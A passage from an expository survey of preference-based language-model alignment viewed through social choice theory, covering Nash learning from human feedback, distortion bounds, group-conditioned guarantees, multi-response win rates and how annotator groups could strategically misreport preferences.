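According to PaLM 2, the model trained only against the reference policy beat that policy 94% of the time but beat the RLHF model only 15% of the time. Beating the reference policy is therefore weak evidence that a model is close to an equilibrium. The self-play model did far better according to the judge used in its training than according to PaLM 2, which suggests that part of its gain was specific to the training judge. The results for 12.5%, 25% and 37.5% also vary by more than the sampling error of about 2 points, so chance differences between training runs may matter. Munos and colleagues say the experiment was not meant to show that NLHF is better than RLHF.

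Swamy and colleagues tested SPO on simulated control tasks, not on language models. In one test, the combined preferences of several subpopulations formed a cycle. SPO consistently approached the maximal lottery, while a method with a reward model always settled on a single behaviour. This is closer to a test of conflicting groups, but it measured whether SPO found the maximal lottery, not whether that lottery served each subpopulation well.

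Wu and colleagues trained models with SPPO using 60,000 prompts and a preference model with only 0.4 billion parameters. On AlpacaEval 2.0, an automatic benchmark, the trained Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 had a win rate of 28.5% against GPT-4-Turbo after adjustment for response length, and the trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct had 38.8%. Both gained more than 11 points over their starting models. SPPO also beat repeated rounds of DPO on other benchmarks. But these win rates are averages from an automatic judge and don't measure how well the models served different groups. The models were also far from unbeatable, since GPT-4-Turbo still won most of the comparisons.

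The newer methods perform better on average benchmarks than earlier equilibrium methods, but this doesn't show that they better serve the annotators who usually lose out. Nan and colleagues report that the practical version of ENPO, applied to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, consistently beat the RLHF and NLHF baselines they tested with the same amount of compute. The multiplayer method also beat earlier NLHF methods on instruction-following benchmarks, and did better when annotators had varied preferences. That last result is more relevant to groups that disagree, but it still measures overall quality.

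Horwitz and colleagues looked beyond the average and found that risk-adjusted training improved safety across categories of harm, including some held out from training, without a statistically significant fall in the preference win rate. But those categories are kinds of harm, not groups of people who want opposite things. Vojnović trained three language models on three attributes of a human-rated dataset, and the models settled on the response that his weighted sum predicted. This supports his account of how the models' goals combine, but response attributes, like harm categories, are only a stand-in for groups.

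To test equilibrium training for groups that disagree, researchers would need to report each group's win rate against both the reference policy and the strongest rival. They would also need to measure how much each group likes the responses, because win rates don't show this.

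## What the equilibrium guarantees to the population and to each group

Because win rates don't measure how much people like a response, a policy that no rival beats could give them much less utility on average than some other policy would. Researchers who study voting rules measure this loss by distortion, the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that a method achieves:

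$$\text{distortion}(\pi) = \frac{\max_{\pi'} \bar U(\pi')}{\bar U(\pi)}.$$

Here $\bar U$ is the average over the whole population. A distortion of 1 means no policy would do better, and a distortion of 2 means people get half the utility they could have had. The distortion of a training method is its largest value over all possible populations.

### Why noisy choices help

For a new pair of responses, A and B, suppose 60% of people value A at 0.6 and B at 0.5, while the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 1. The average utility is 0.36 for A and 0.70 for B. If everyone always picks the response they value more, A wins 60% of the comparisons. Pooled training and the maximal lottery (the policy that no other policy beats) then both choose A, with a distortion of 0.70/0.36, or about 1.94.

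The result improves if people make mistakes.

| Comparison sharpness η | Share of choices for A | Winner | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | B | 1 |
| 5 | 38% | B | 1 |
| 10 | 44% | B | 1 |
| 20 | 53% | A | 1.94 |
| No mistakes | 60% | A | 1.94 |

Members of the majority hardly care which response they get, so when choices are noisy they often pick B. Members of the minority care a lot, so they make fewer mistakes. B wins until the sharpness reaches about 16, at which point members of the majority pick A 83% of the time. Similarly, in the earlier example of three equal groups and a bland reply worth 0.1 to everybody, the maximal lottery chooses the bland reply, with a distortion of 3.3, only if the sharpness is above about 11.

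*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) turned this effect into a guarantee. In the older theory of distortion, people never make mistakes, and the worst-case distortion grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of responses, even for the best rule that uses lotteries. That bound is no help with a language model, which has an astronomical number of possible responses. With noisy choices, the bound for the best method depends only on $\eta$.

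### From the equilibrium to a bound

Win rates can mislead because the logistic curve is nearly straight for small differences in utility but flattens for large ones, so strong preferences count for too little. The proof measures how far the curve is from a straight line.

Let $L = \sigma'(0) = \tfrac14$ be the slope of the curve at its centre, and let $\ell = (\sigma(\eta) - \tfrac12)/\eta$ be its average slope from the centre to the largest possible difference. Because the curve flattens, $\ell$ is smaller than $L$. For any two utilities $u$ and $v$ between 0 and 1,

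$$\sigma\big(\eta(u - v)\big) - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \eta\,(L u - \ell v).$$

To check this, suppose first that $u \ge v$. The curve lies below its tangent at the centre, so the left side is at most $\eta L(u-v)$. Replacing the $L$ in front of $v$ with the smaller $\ell$ cannot lower this bound. If $u < v$, the left side is at most $\eta\ell(u-v)$, and replacing the $\ell$ in front of $u$ with the larger $L$ cannot lower that bound.

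Now let $\pi^*$ be the equilibrium policy and $\pi^{\circ}$ the policy with the highest average utility. No rival wins more than half its comparisons against $\pi^*$, and $\pi^{\circ}$ is one of the rivals. The right side of the inequality is linear in the two utilities, so averaging it over people and responses gives

$$0 \;\le\; P(\pi^* \succ \pi^{\circ}) - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \eta\,\big(L\,\bar U(\pi^*) - \ell\,\bar U(\pi^{\circ})\big).$$

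Rearranging gives the bound:

$$\frac{\bar U(\pi^{\circ})}{\bar U(\pi^*)} \;\le\; \frac{L}{\ell} \;=\; \frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{e^{\eta}+1}{e^{\eta}-1}.$$

The bound on distortion is 1.08 at $\eta = 1$, 2.53 at $\eta = 5$ and about $\eta/2$ for large $\eta$. Gölz and colleagues give the example of people who, 1% of the time, pick their least favourite response over their favourite. For these people, the sharpness $\eta$ is about 4.6 and the distortion is at most 2.34, so the equilibrium policy achieves at least 43% of the best possible average utility.

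The proof still works if both players must stay within a fixed KL divergence of the reference policy, but the benchmark becomes the best policy within that limit. NLHF normally uses a KL penalty instead, and its policy is then compared only with policies that are no further from the reference policy than it is. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because a penalty large enough to keep the model at the reference policy would satisfy it perfectly.

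### Why no method can do better

Gölz and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee a lower distortion if each person makes only one comparison. Suppose $\eta = 5$. About 20% of people value one response at 1 and all others at 0. The other 80% value that response at 0 and all others at 0.1. The minority's strong preference and the majority's weak one balance exactly, so every pair of responses splits the population 50–50.

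The special response has an average utility of 0.20, and each of the others has 0.08. But the comparisons look like coin tosses whichever response is special, so a method can only guess which one it is. With many responses, it nearly always guesses wrong, and the distortion is then close to 2.48. Weakening the majority's preference further and adjusting the group sizes to match raises the distortion to the bound of 2.53.

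If people make several comparisons each, a method could find the special response by looking for users who pick the same response every time. Pooled training and maximal lotteries don't use such patterns. Gölz and colleagues show that the limit still applies to both methods, and to any method that rarely chooses a response that loses to all the others.

### How much pooled rewards can lose

For pooled training without a KL limit, the proof has to use the inequality twice, so the upper bound on distortion is the square of the equilibrium's bound, or 6.4 at $\eta = 5$. The true worst case may be lower, but for large $\eta$ it is at least about $\eta$, twice the equilibrium's.

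With a KL limit, the distortion of pooled training can grow exponentially with $\eta$. Suppose $\eta = 5$ and there are three responses.

| Response | Utility for 97% of people | Utility for 3% of people | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.2 | 0 | 0.194 |
| Y | 0 | 1 | 0.030 |
| Z | 1 | 0 | 0.970 |

Suppose also that Z makes up 99% of the responses in the comparison data, so the rewards of X and Y depend almost entirely on how often they beat Z. X beats Z 3.2% of the time. Y beats it 3.6% of the time, because the few people who like Y nearly always choose it, so Y gets a higher reward than X. This would do no harm if the model could give Z. But if the reference policy almost never gives Z, and the KL limit only allows the model to move between X and Y, pooled training chooses Y, with a distortion of 6.5. NLHF would choose X, because X beats Y 71% of the time.

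If the developer doesn't draw the two responses in each comparison independently, the distortion of pooled training is unbounded for every $\eta$. Gölz and colleagues note that this matters for leaderboards such as LMArena, which rank chatbots by fitting one Bradley-Terry model to everyone's votes and show new and highly ranked chatbots more often.

Pooled training usually need not do as badly as these results suggest. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026), Oko, Ulichney and colleagues traced the exponential loss to the mismatch between the responses in the comparison data and those the reference policy gives. They studied a version of RLHF that caps extreme rewards before training the policy. In a representative case, its distortion is roughly proportional to $\eta B$, where $B$ measures the mismatch on a logarithmic scale. If the developer draws the compared responses from the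 reference policy, the distortion is at most a constant times $\eta$, which is the best possible apart from the constant.

Developers therefore have little reason to switch to NLHF to improve average utility if they collect fresh comparisons of the model's own responses, but they have more reason to switch if they reuse comparisons of other models' responses.

### What the bound assumes

The guarantee requires everyone to have the same comparison sharpness. In the example with responses A and B, B wins if everybody's sharpness is 1 or if everybody's is 10. But if the majority's is 10 and the minority's is 1, A wins with 55% of the choices, because the minority's noisier answers understate how strongly its members prefer B.

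Distortion also depends on where each person's utility scale starts. If we subtract 0.5 from both of the majority's utilities, its members value A at 0.1 and B at 0. Every comparison stays the same, but the distortion of choosing A rises from 1.94 to 6.67. A guarantee about a ratio of utilities is therefore clear only if we define what zero utility means, for instance the value of a worthless reply.

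The guarantee's main limitation is that it covers only the population's average utility. In the running example with responses A, B and C, always giving A has the highest average utility, 0.6. Its distortion is therefore 1, the best possible, even though group 2 gets no utility. Gölz and colleagues accept that a high average is necessary but not sufficient for a population that disagrees.

### The same guarantee for every group

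*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the bound to groups by letting the policy depend on who is asking. Its method, Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF), compares each group's average utility with what the group would get from the single lottery that suits it best. With enough data, no group's distortion exceeds the bound for the whole population.

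No shared policy can guarantee this bound to every group. In the running example, each group gets a utility of 1 from its best lottery, but no shared policy gives the worse-off group more than 0.545. At least one group therefore has a distortion of 1.83 or more, which exceeds the bound of 1.08 at $\eta = 1$. A policy conditioned on each user's group can give A to group 1 and B to group 2. The population's average utility is then 1, compared with 0.6 for the best shared lottery.

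Groups can overlap, so running NLHF separately on each group doesn't determine which lottery a user should get. A user may be young, religious and a parent at once, but can get only one lottery. A developer who trained a separate policy for every combination would soon run out of data, since 20 yes-or-no characteristics have more than a million combinations.

GLHF instead keeps one lottery and one weight for each group. It gives a user a weighted mixture of their groups' lotteries, and the user then compares two responses. All of those groups' lotteries shift towards the response the user prefers. A group also gains weight if its own lottery did better than the mixture. The final policy is the average of the policies from every round.

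The guarantee says that, within each group, no fixed lottery beats the policy by more than a small margin. The derivation in the previous section on the bound then works within the group. For a group with population share $\rho_g$, the margin is of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{(m-1)\,\big(1 + \tau + \log(G/\delta)\big)}{N\rho_g}},$$

where $m$ is the number of responses, $\tau$ the KL limit, $G$ the number of groups, $N$ the number of comparisons and $\delta$ the chance that the guarantee fails. (A very slowly growing term is left out.) Adding groups costs little because $G$ appears inside a logarithm. Size matters much more, because a group with 1% of the population needs 100 times as many comparisons in total as a group that includes everyone.

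The full formula requires about two million comparisons for a single prompt to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that a group with 10% of the population never prefers another lottery by more than 55 to 45. This figure assumes four responses, six groups and $\tau = 0.5$.

Groups whose members agree get a better guarantee. With unlimited data and $\eta = 5$, the average utility a group loses under GLHF is at most 1.53 times the difference between what members would get on average from their individual favourites and what they would get from the group's best single lottery. If all the members share a favourite and the KL limit allows the model to always give it, this difference is zero and the distortion approaches 1. The benefit therefore depends on choosing groups so that membership predicts what people want. If the groups are two regions with the same mix of tastes, GLHF can meet its guarantee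 in both while the minority in each gets nothing.

### Coffee ratings and synthetic raters

Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They looked at six overlapping groups: everyone, and groups defined by age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. They treated the ratings as utilities and simulated one comparison for each person in the training data. In the main test, people always chose the coffee they had rated higher, a case in which the theoretical bound is infinite.

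In a second test, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six fixed explanations of why the sky is blue while playing 16 personas that differed in age, education, technical background and preferred style. The researchers combined these ratings into 1,497 synthetic respondents. The table gives the average distortion of the worst-served group, measured on respondents who were not in the training data.

| Method | Coffee | Answers about the sky |
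|---|---|---|
| GLHF | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF without group information | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| NLHF | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Untrained policy, all options equally likely | 1.12 | 1.74 |

Under GLHF, the worst-served group on coffee got about 93% of the utility of its best lottery, compared with 78% under NLHF. Most of this gain comes from knowing people's groups, since GLHF did little better than NLHF without that information. GLHF still did better with noisy choices. At $\eta = 4$, it scored 1.09 on coffee and 1.06 on the answers, while NLHF scored 1.27 and 1.32 (lower is better).

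The most revealing result is that, on coffee, training on everyone's preferences together raised the population's average utility but left the worst-served group worse off than no training at all. GLHF beat the untrained policy by only 0.04, and at low sharpness a version that compared random pairs did slightly worse than the untrained policy. The untrained policy did badly on the sky partly because two of the six answers were factually wrong.

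Neither test trained a language model. The researchers used a reserved part of the data to help choose the groups, and deliberately included some whose tastes differed from the average. That is a reasonable way to check whether the method works, but groups chosen without such data might benefit less.

### The cost of knowing a user's groups

GLHF requires information about each user's groups both in training and whenever the model answers. Brodkey and colleagues point out that chatbot services already hold information such as custom instructions, settings and memories of past conversations. But people may be least willing to reveal the groups that matter most. To choose the right reply for a grieving user, the model would have to ask whether they are religious or infer it from what they have said before. Some users would find either intrusive.

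Group membership also predicts preferences only on average. A religious user who wants practical advice would get a reply meant for other believers, and the group's guarantee could still hold. A developer could let people choose the style of reply directly, which would make demographic groups less necessary.

The model must still reply to people who reveal nothing about themselves. The developer can treat them as a separate group, but its members may disagree as much as the whole population does. Brodkey and colleagues prove that when the available information gives no indication of people's preferences, no method can improve on the population's worst-case bound. The developer still has to choose a shared default for these users.

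### Letting users choose from several responses

Another way to serve people without knowing their groups is to show them several responses and let them pick. Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, ask how often a model that offers $k$ responses can win against any rival that offers one. The model wins if the user likes at least one of its responses as much as the rival's. The best win rate that any method can guarantee is

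$$\frac{k}{k+1},$$

so one response guarantees 50%, two guarantee 67% and nine guarantee 90%.

The proof again uses von Neumann's theorem. If the rival reveals its policy first, the model can draw its $k$ responses from that same policy. All $k+1$ responses then come from one distribution, so by symmetry the rival's is the user's sole favourite at most $1/(k+1)$ of the time. By the theorem, the order of play makes no difference, so some way of choosing $k$ responses does as well without knowing the rival's policy. No method can guarantee a lower rate, because if there are very many responses and every ranking of them is equally common, some response that the model rarely offers will beat all $k$ for almost $1/(k+1)$ of people.

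Drawing more samples from an ordinary NLHF policy may add almost nothing to its win rate. If 51% of people prefer one of two responses, the equilibrium policy always gives that response, so a hundred samples are all the same and the win rate against the other response stays at 51%.

Cai and Zheng fix this with a different game, in which each of $k+1$ players gives one response and wins only if the user prefers it to all the others. At an equilibrium where all players use the same policy, each wins at most $1/(k+1)$ of the time, and none could win more often by switching to another policy. Sampling $k$ responses from that policy therefore achieves the best guaranteed win rate. The multiplayer game of Wu, Huang and colleagues, by contrast, still has the ordinary NLHF policy as an equilibrium.

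For two samples in the running example, the new equilibrium policy gives A 47% of the time, B 36% and C 17%. The table shows the results if users pick the response they like better.

| Two responses on offer | Group 1's utility | Group 2's utility | Lowest win rate against a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples from the maximal lottery (A twice) | 1 | 0 | 60% |
| Samples from the new equilibrium | 0.81 | 0.68 | 83% |
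| A and B together | 1 | 1 | 100% |

Independent samples serve group 2 much better than two copies of A, but they sometimes repeat a response or leave out a group's favourite. Offering A and B together avoids both problems. Cai and Zheng prefer independent samples because existing training methods produce one response at a time, and a policy over sets of responses would have far more possibilities to learn. But in a small example, a developer could ask the model for two different answers.

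The new game is also harder to solve. With more than two players, there is no general proof that self-play reaches an equilibrium. Cai and Zheng show only that if a simple form of gradient training converges, it converges to an equilibrium. They have stronger convergence results for a related game in which the rival draws $\ell$ responses from a fixed policy. The best guaranteed win rate in that game is $k/(k+\ell)$.

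The guarantee protects only groups above a certain size. When the model offers nine responses, it must sometimes include any response that is the favourite of more than 10% of people, but it need never include a smaller group's favourite. Users also have to read the responses, and a grieving person may not want to compare nine messages of sympathy. Cai and Zheng suggest that a small auxiliary model could choose for the user, based on the user's characteristics and past conversations. The service would then need personal information, which offering several responses was meant to avoid.

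## When groups can misreport their preferences

The guarantees above assume that people report their preferences honestly. But a group that knows how a developer will combine the reports may do better by misreporting. This creates another game, in which the players are the groups and each chooses what to report. In NLHF, the players are two policies and the preferences are fixed. An equilibrium of the reporting game is a set of reports where no group can do better by changing only its own. A training method is strategyproof if honesty is each group's best choice whatever the other groups report.

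Suppose that in the running example group 1 is 52% of the population, group 2 is 48%, and the developer maximises the share-weighted sum without a KL penalty.

| Group 1's reported utility for C | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C | Response | True utilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (honest) | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.552 | C | 0.6 and 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.448 | A | 1 and 0 |

Group 1 can get its favourite, A, by understating how much it likes the compromise, C. Any report below about 0.54 works and leaves group 2 with nothing. Group 2 could respond by overstating how much it likes C, and a report above 0.65 would make C win again. But group 1 can then report 0 for C, which keeps C's value at or below 0.48 whatever group 2 reports. As long as reports must lie between 0 and 1, group 1 can always get A, so every equilibrium gives the larger group its favourite, even though the rule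 is meant to reflect how much people care.

In the worst case, even one person who misreports their preferences can do a lot of damage. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) describes a choice between two responses. All labelers but one value the first response, and the second is worth almost nothing to anybody. But the second has many bullet points, say, which nobody cares about. The remaining labeler slightly prefers the second response and claims to love bullet points, so training switches to that response. The example is extreme because this labeler is allowed to claim a preference as strong as everyone else's combined.

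### Appearing worse off

A group gains influence under a weighted sum by seeming to have more at stake, and under maximin by seeming worse off. Suppose group 2 reports a tenth of its true utilities and group 1 reports honestly. The maximin lottery then gives B 85% of the time and C 15%. Group 2's true utility rises from 0.545 to 0.92, while group 1's falls to 0.09. If group 1 also divides its utilities by ten, the lottery is the same as when both groups report honestly, and each gets 0.545.

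A developer can stop this by making every group's reports run from 0 to 1, but group 2 can still misreport its middle option. If it reports 0.41 for C instead of 0.5, the probability of C falls from 91% to 84%, and group 2's true utility rises to 0.58. This is risky, because if group 2 reports less than 0.4, the maximin lottery becomes a coin toss between A and B, and the group's true utility falls to 0.5.

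Kleine Buening and colleagues use a similar example to prove that MaxMin-RLHF is not strategyproof. One labeler raises their utility from 0.5 to 0.75 by pretending to get nothing from a response they find acceptable. The calculation assumes that the policy always gives the same response. If it can randomise, the labeler still gains by misreporting, but their utility is only 0.64.

### Lies about rankings

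A maximal lottery ignores how strongly people say they feel, so exaggeration cannot change it. With a 52–48 split, A beats every other response whatever group 2 reports, and group 1 already gets its favourite, so neither group can gain by lying.

Pooled training is easier to manipulate because a response's Borda score depends on how it compares with every alternative. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* therefore treats annotators as strategic agents once they understand how the developer combines their answers. If everyone chooses according to their group's reported ranking, the 52–48 split gives these results.

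| Group 1's reported ranking | Group 2's reported ranking | Highest Borda score |
|---|---|---|
| A, C, B (honest) | B, C, A (honest) | A |
| A, C, B (honest) | C, B, A | C |
| A, B, C | C, B, A | A |
| A, B, C | B, C, A (honest) | B |

In each row after the first, one group has switched to its best reply to the other group's report in the row above. From the last row, group 1's best reply is to be honest again, which restarts the cycle. No pair of fixed reports is an equilibrium, because group 1 always has a report that gets A and group 2 always has one that gets at least C. There is an equilibrium in which both groups randomise between the reports in the table. On average, group 1 then gets 0.71 and group 2 gets 0.33, whereas group 2 would get nothing if both were honest.

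Under maximal lotteries, a group can also sometimes gain by misreporting its ranking. Suppose 45% of people rank the responses B, A, C, 35% rank them A, B, C, and 20% rank them C, A, B. A is the Condorcet winner, so the lottery always gives A. If the first group instead claims to rank them B, C, A, then C appears to beat A by 65 to 35. This creates a cycle, and the lottery changes to 60% A, 30% B and 10% C. If the first group values B at 1, A at 0.5 and C at 0, its average utility rises from 0.5 to 0.6.

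*Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences* (2022) reports that maximal lotteries satisfy only a weak form of strategyproofness. It also cites a finding that voters can manipulate them in most cases where every option loses to some other. Voters cannot manipulate them if the number of voters is odd and every permitted set of reports has a Condorcet winner, an option that beats each of the others by majority vote. According to a theorem cited in *Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes on Super Condorcet Domains* (2023), choosing that winner is then the only strategyproof rule that is not a dictatorship and does not exclude any option in advance. But a developer cannot forbid reports that create a cycle.

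The proportional method of Kim and colleagues isn't strictly strategyproof either, but it limits how much a group can gain by misreporting. Kim and colleagues assume that a group cares only about the probability of its favourite, and under that assumption a group always benefits from naming its favourite honestly. With the 52–48 split, the method chooses A 35% of the time if the groups report honestly. If group 1 claims to rank C last, the method stops choosing C and chooses A 52% of the time. But this lie lowers group 1's utility in the example from 0.55 to 0.52, because the group also values C.

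### The price of ruling out lies

In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that if a voting rule always picks a single option, and three or more options can win, then either some voter can sometimes gain by misreporting or the rule is a dictatorship, in which one voter's favourite always wins. Gibbard later extended the result to rules that use lotteries. He showed that if no voter can ever gain by misreporting under such a rule, then the rule is a random choice among simpler rules, each of which either depends on only one voter or chooses between two fixed options.

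Under one rule that removes any benefit from lying, the model gives the favourite response of a person chosen at random. With the 52–48 split, this rule leaves both groups worse off than always giving C.

Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that, with $k$ labelers, a strategyproof method can guarantee at most $1/k$ of the best possible welfare. Under a dictatorship, for example, the dictator's favourite response may be worth 1 to the dictator and nothing to anybody else, while another response is worth almost 1 to everyone, so choosing the favourite gives only about $1/k$ of the best possible welfare.

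The proof for lotteries is incomplete because it overlooks rules that sometimes give a person's second choice. One such rule gives a random person's first or second choice with equal probability. It is strategyproof and achieves about half of the maximum in the example. For rules that use only rankings, we can fix the proof by moving the widely liked response further down everybody's list. The bound is a worst case, and people who broadly agree would lose much less.

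### Charging for influence

Charging the groups money is one way around these theorems. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, study the RLHF Game, in which the players are groups that share one model, such as departments of a company or hospitals in a city. Each group reports its size and a reward function. The provider then charges each group and trains the model to maximise the sum of the reported rewards, weighted by group size, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

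Without charges, lying usually pays. If a group gets at least some value from every response, it can always gain by understating the value of its least favourite. Sun and colleagues remove this incentive with a version of the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payment, which charges each group for the loss it causes the others:

$$\text{payment}_g = \text{others' best total without } g \;-\; \text{others' total under the chosen policy}.$$

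Both totals include the penalty. In the 52–48 example without a penalty, the model would give B if group 1 were absent, and group 2's share-weighted utility would be 0.48.

| Group 1's report for C | Response | Group 1's weighted utility | Payment | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (honest) | C | 0.312 | 0.24 | 0.072 |
| 0.4 | A | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.04 |

After the payment, group 1's net result is the true weighted sum minus 0.48. Group 1 cannot influence the 0.48, so it does best when the true sum is as large as possible, and honest reporting achieves this. Honesty is therefore each group's best choice even if others lie, so it is also an equilibrium. If training distorts each reported reward by at most $\varepsilon$, a group with $w$ members can gain at most $2w\varepsilon$ by misreporting its reward function.

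The method assumes that we can measure satisfaction in money and that a unit of money matters equally to every group. If it matters less to rich groups, they can buy influence more easily than poor ones. Payments may be acceptable among hospitals that share a training bill, but it's hard to imagine charging religious users for a say in how a public chatbot responds to grief. The payments also don't work for maximin or the Nash product, because those objectives are not sums of the groups' satisfaction.

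Calculating the payments exactly requires an extra training run for each group. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. One uses versions of the model saved during the main run, which weakens the guarantee of honesty. The other stops the extra runs early, which preserves the guarantee but can produce negative payments. They tested the payments on Llama-2 7B, using two pairs of objectives, such as harmlessness and humour, in place of groups. Without the payments, a group could improve its results by overstating its size or its disagreement with the other group, but with them, honest reporting was best in every case. To save computation, they chose from a fixed set of blended models. They also generated the misreports themselves.

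### Taking the median

Kleine Buening and colleagues prefer to avoid payments, which they say are often impractical. Their method fits a separate reward function for each labeler, with a weight for each feature of a response, and then takes the median weight for each feature across labelers. Suppose five labelers' weights for brevity are −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3. If the last labeler reports 300 instead of 3, the mean rises from 0.6 to 60, but the median stays at 1.

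The method also requires a policy that can set the average level of each feature independently. The policy then produces as much as possible of every feature with a positive median weight and as little as possible of the rest, so people in effect vote on each feature separately. Someone who agrees with the median's sign on a feature already gets what they want, and someone who disagrees would only strengthen the other side by lying. But the developer has to estimate the weights, and estimation errors can change a median's sign. The possible gain from lying shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons per labeler, provided each labeler's comparisons cover everything a policy might do.

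*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) finds that ordinary RLHF can approach a similar vote on each issue. Noisy labelers can manipulate training by changing how often they choose each response. If each labeler always makes the same choice between the same two responses, labelers can only misreport which one they prefer, and under the paper's assumptions they gain nothing by doing so. The Borda example shows that this result does not extend to every set of responses, because A, B and C don't divide into separate issues.

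Both conditions for the median method are hard to meet. A response often cannot be both very short and very detailed, so developers cannot always set features independently. The median can also ignore a minority completely. With a 52–48 split, every median weight comes from group 1, the majority.

Kleine Buening and colleagues claim that the welfare loss disappears as the numbers of labelers and comparisons grow, because the median approaches the mean. Their proof assumes only that extreme preferences are rare, which isn't enough. If 60% of people give a feature a weight of 1 and 40% give it −2, the median weight is 1 and the mean is −0.2, however many people take part. The claim holds when preferences are spread symmetrically. The sign estimator is limited by the same assumption.

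### How far the KL penalty helps

A KL penalty reduces the effect of any one report. According to *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* (2025), the penalised policy generalises the exponential mechanism, a standard method for protecting privacy. If one report can change the reward of any response by at most $\Delta$, it can change the probability of any response by a factor of at most $e^{2\Delta/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. The paper uses this bound to limit what the model's output reveals about one person's data. The bound also limits the gain from lying, because a person whose utilities are never negative cannot increase their expected utility by more than the same factor.

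For one person among 1,000 with utilities between 0 and 1, $\Delta$ is 0.001 under the weighted sum. With $\beta = 0.1$, that person can gain at most 2% by lying. But if everyone in group 1 lies together, $\Delta$ is 0.52 and the bound allows their gain to exceed a factor of 30,000. The penalty therefore makes the method approximately strategyproof for individuals, but gives no useful guarantee against large groups that coordinate.

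Even so, the penalty can remove a large group's incentive to tell a particular lie. The table shows group 1's true utility with a uniform reference policy.

| $\beta$ | Reports 0.6 for C (honest) | Reports 0.4 for C |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.600 | 1.000 |
| 0.01 | 0.615 | 0.982 |
| 0.1 | 0.599 | 0.599 |

At $\beta = 0.1$, the lie shifts probability away from C, with about 60% of it going to A and 40% to B. Group 1 values that mixture almost exactly as much as C. However, if group 1 can also scale up its reported utilities, doubling them all raises its true utility to 0.94.

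### Influencers, principals and competing models

Cai and colleagues group the RLHF Game with a broader model of influence, the Battling Influencers Game. In *The Battling Influencers Game*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues treat the players as people or organisations that supply training data. Each player chooses a position within fixed limits, and the trained model's position is a weighted combination of them all. Each player wants the result to be as close as possible to its own target. If all the targets are different, then in every equilibrium where no player randomises, at most one player chooses a position that is not at a limit.

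For example, suppose two players choose positions from 0 to 6, the model adopts the average, and the players' targets are 1 and 4. Honest reports would give 2.5, but at equilibrium the players choose 0 and 6, which gives 3. If the targets are 1 and 2, the equilibrium positions are 0 and 4, which give 2, so the second player gets exactly what it wants by reporting a position on the other side of the centre. In both cases, strategic reporting replaces the average of the targets with the median of three numbers: the two targets and the centre of the scale. This work is purely theoretical, and it treats a group's whole contribution as one position, which is much simpler than a preference dataset.

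*Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents CAGE, a method in which the players are objectives, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Each objective offers incentives that change a language model's probabilities as it writes, without retraining the model. An objective benefits when the model produces text that scores well on it, but the incentives it offers are subtracted from that benefit, so it has a reason to limit its offer. It also cannot offer more than its own weighted reward. At equilibrium, no objective gains by changing its offer.

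Chen and colleagues prove that the equilibrium policy is unique. Each objective's offers are subtracted from its own payoff, so it can offer less for a response that other objectives also reward. Suppose two objectives both value one response at 1 and another at 0, the original model gives each response half the time, and the penalty weight is 0.1. Each objective offers about 0.10 for the good response, compared with 0.20 if it were alone, and the trained model gives that response 89% of the time. A model trained to maximise the sum of the two rewards, with the same penalty, would give it almost always.

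Chen and colleagues also describe the equilibrium as the best policy for a weighted sum of rewards, minus penalties for moving away from the original model and for making any response much rarer. This formula can fail when objectives conflict. For the two groups in the 52–48 example, with the same penalty weight and a uniform starting policy, it predicts no change. But group 1 could then gain by offering a small incentive for A, so that is not an equilibrium.

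Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Active Alignment*, study competition among language models that run social media accounts. Each model chooses how much to imitate different groups of people. It gains from appealing to large groups and loses from inconsistency and from resembling its competitors. At equilibrium, no model can gain by changing its mixture of groups. Wang and colleagues find that every model may ignore the same group, an outcome they call political exclusion, and that models trained to reason step by step can make it worse.

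With two groups, the inconsistency penalty is the same for every mixture, so the outcome depends on the other two terms. Suppose the groups are 90% and 10% of the population, and audience size counts twice as much as avoiding overlap. The larger group's advantage in audience size is then $2 \times (0.9 - 0.1) = 1.6$. The most a model can lose by overlapping with one competitor is 1, so two models both serve only the larger group. Competition between the models therefore excludes the smaller group, even though nobody misreports their preferences. With three models, the possible loss from overlap rises to 2, which exceeds 1.6, so at least one of them does better by serving the smaller group. A platform could also prevent exclusion by rewarding models more for differing from each other.

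### Evidence from real annotators

These studies rely on proofs and simulations, and none observed real annotators lying to steer a model. Paid annotators may have little reason to lie, since they often don't know how a developer will use their answers and may never use the model. Organised groups that give feedback on a public chatbot could have much stronger incentives to lie.

Studies of real annotators show inconsistency, which is a different problem from strategic misreporting. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that annotators who judged harm inconsistently also tended to be more permissive. Using only the most consistent annotators changed the majority label for 17 prompts, while using only the least consistent changed it for 11. Careless answers can therefore unintentionally bias a model, so a developer who finds biased reports cannot assume that the annotators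 were strategic.
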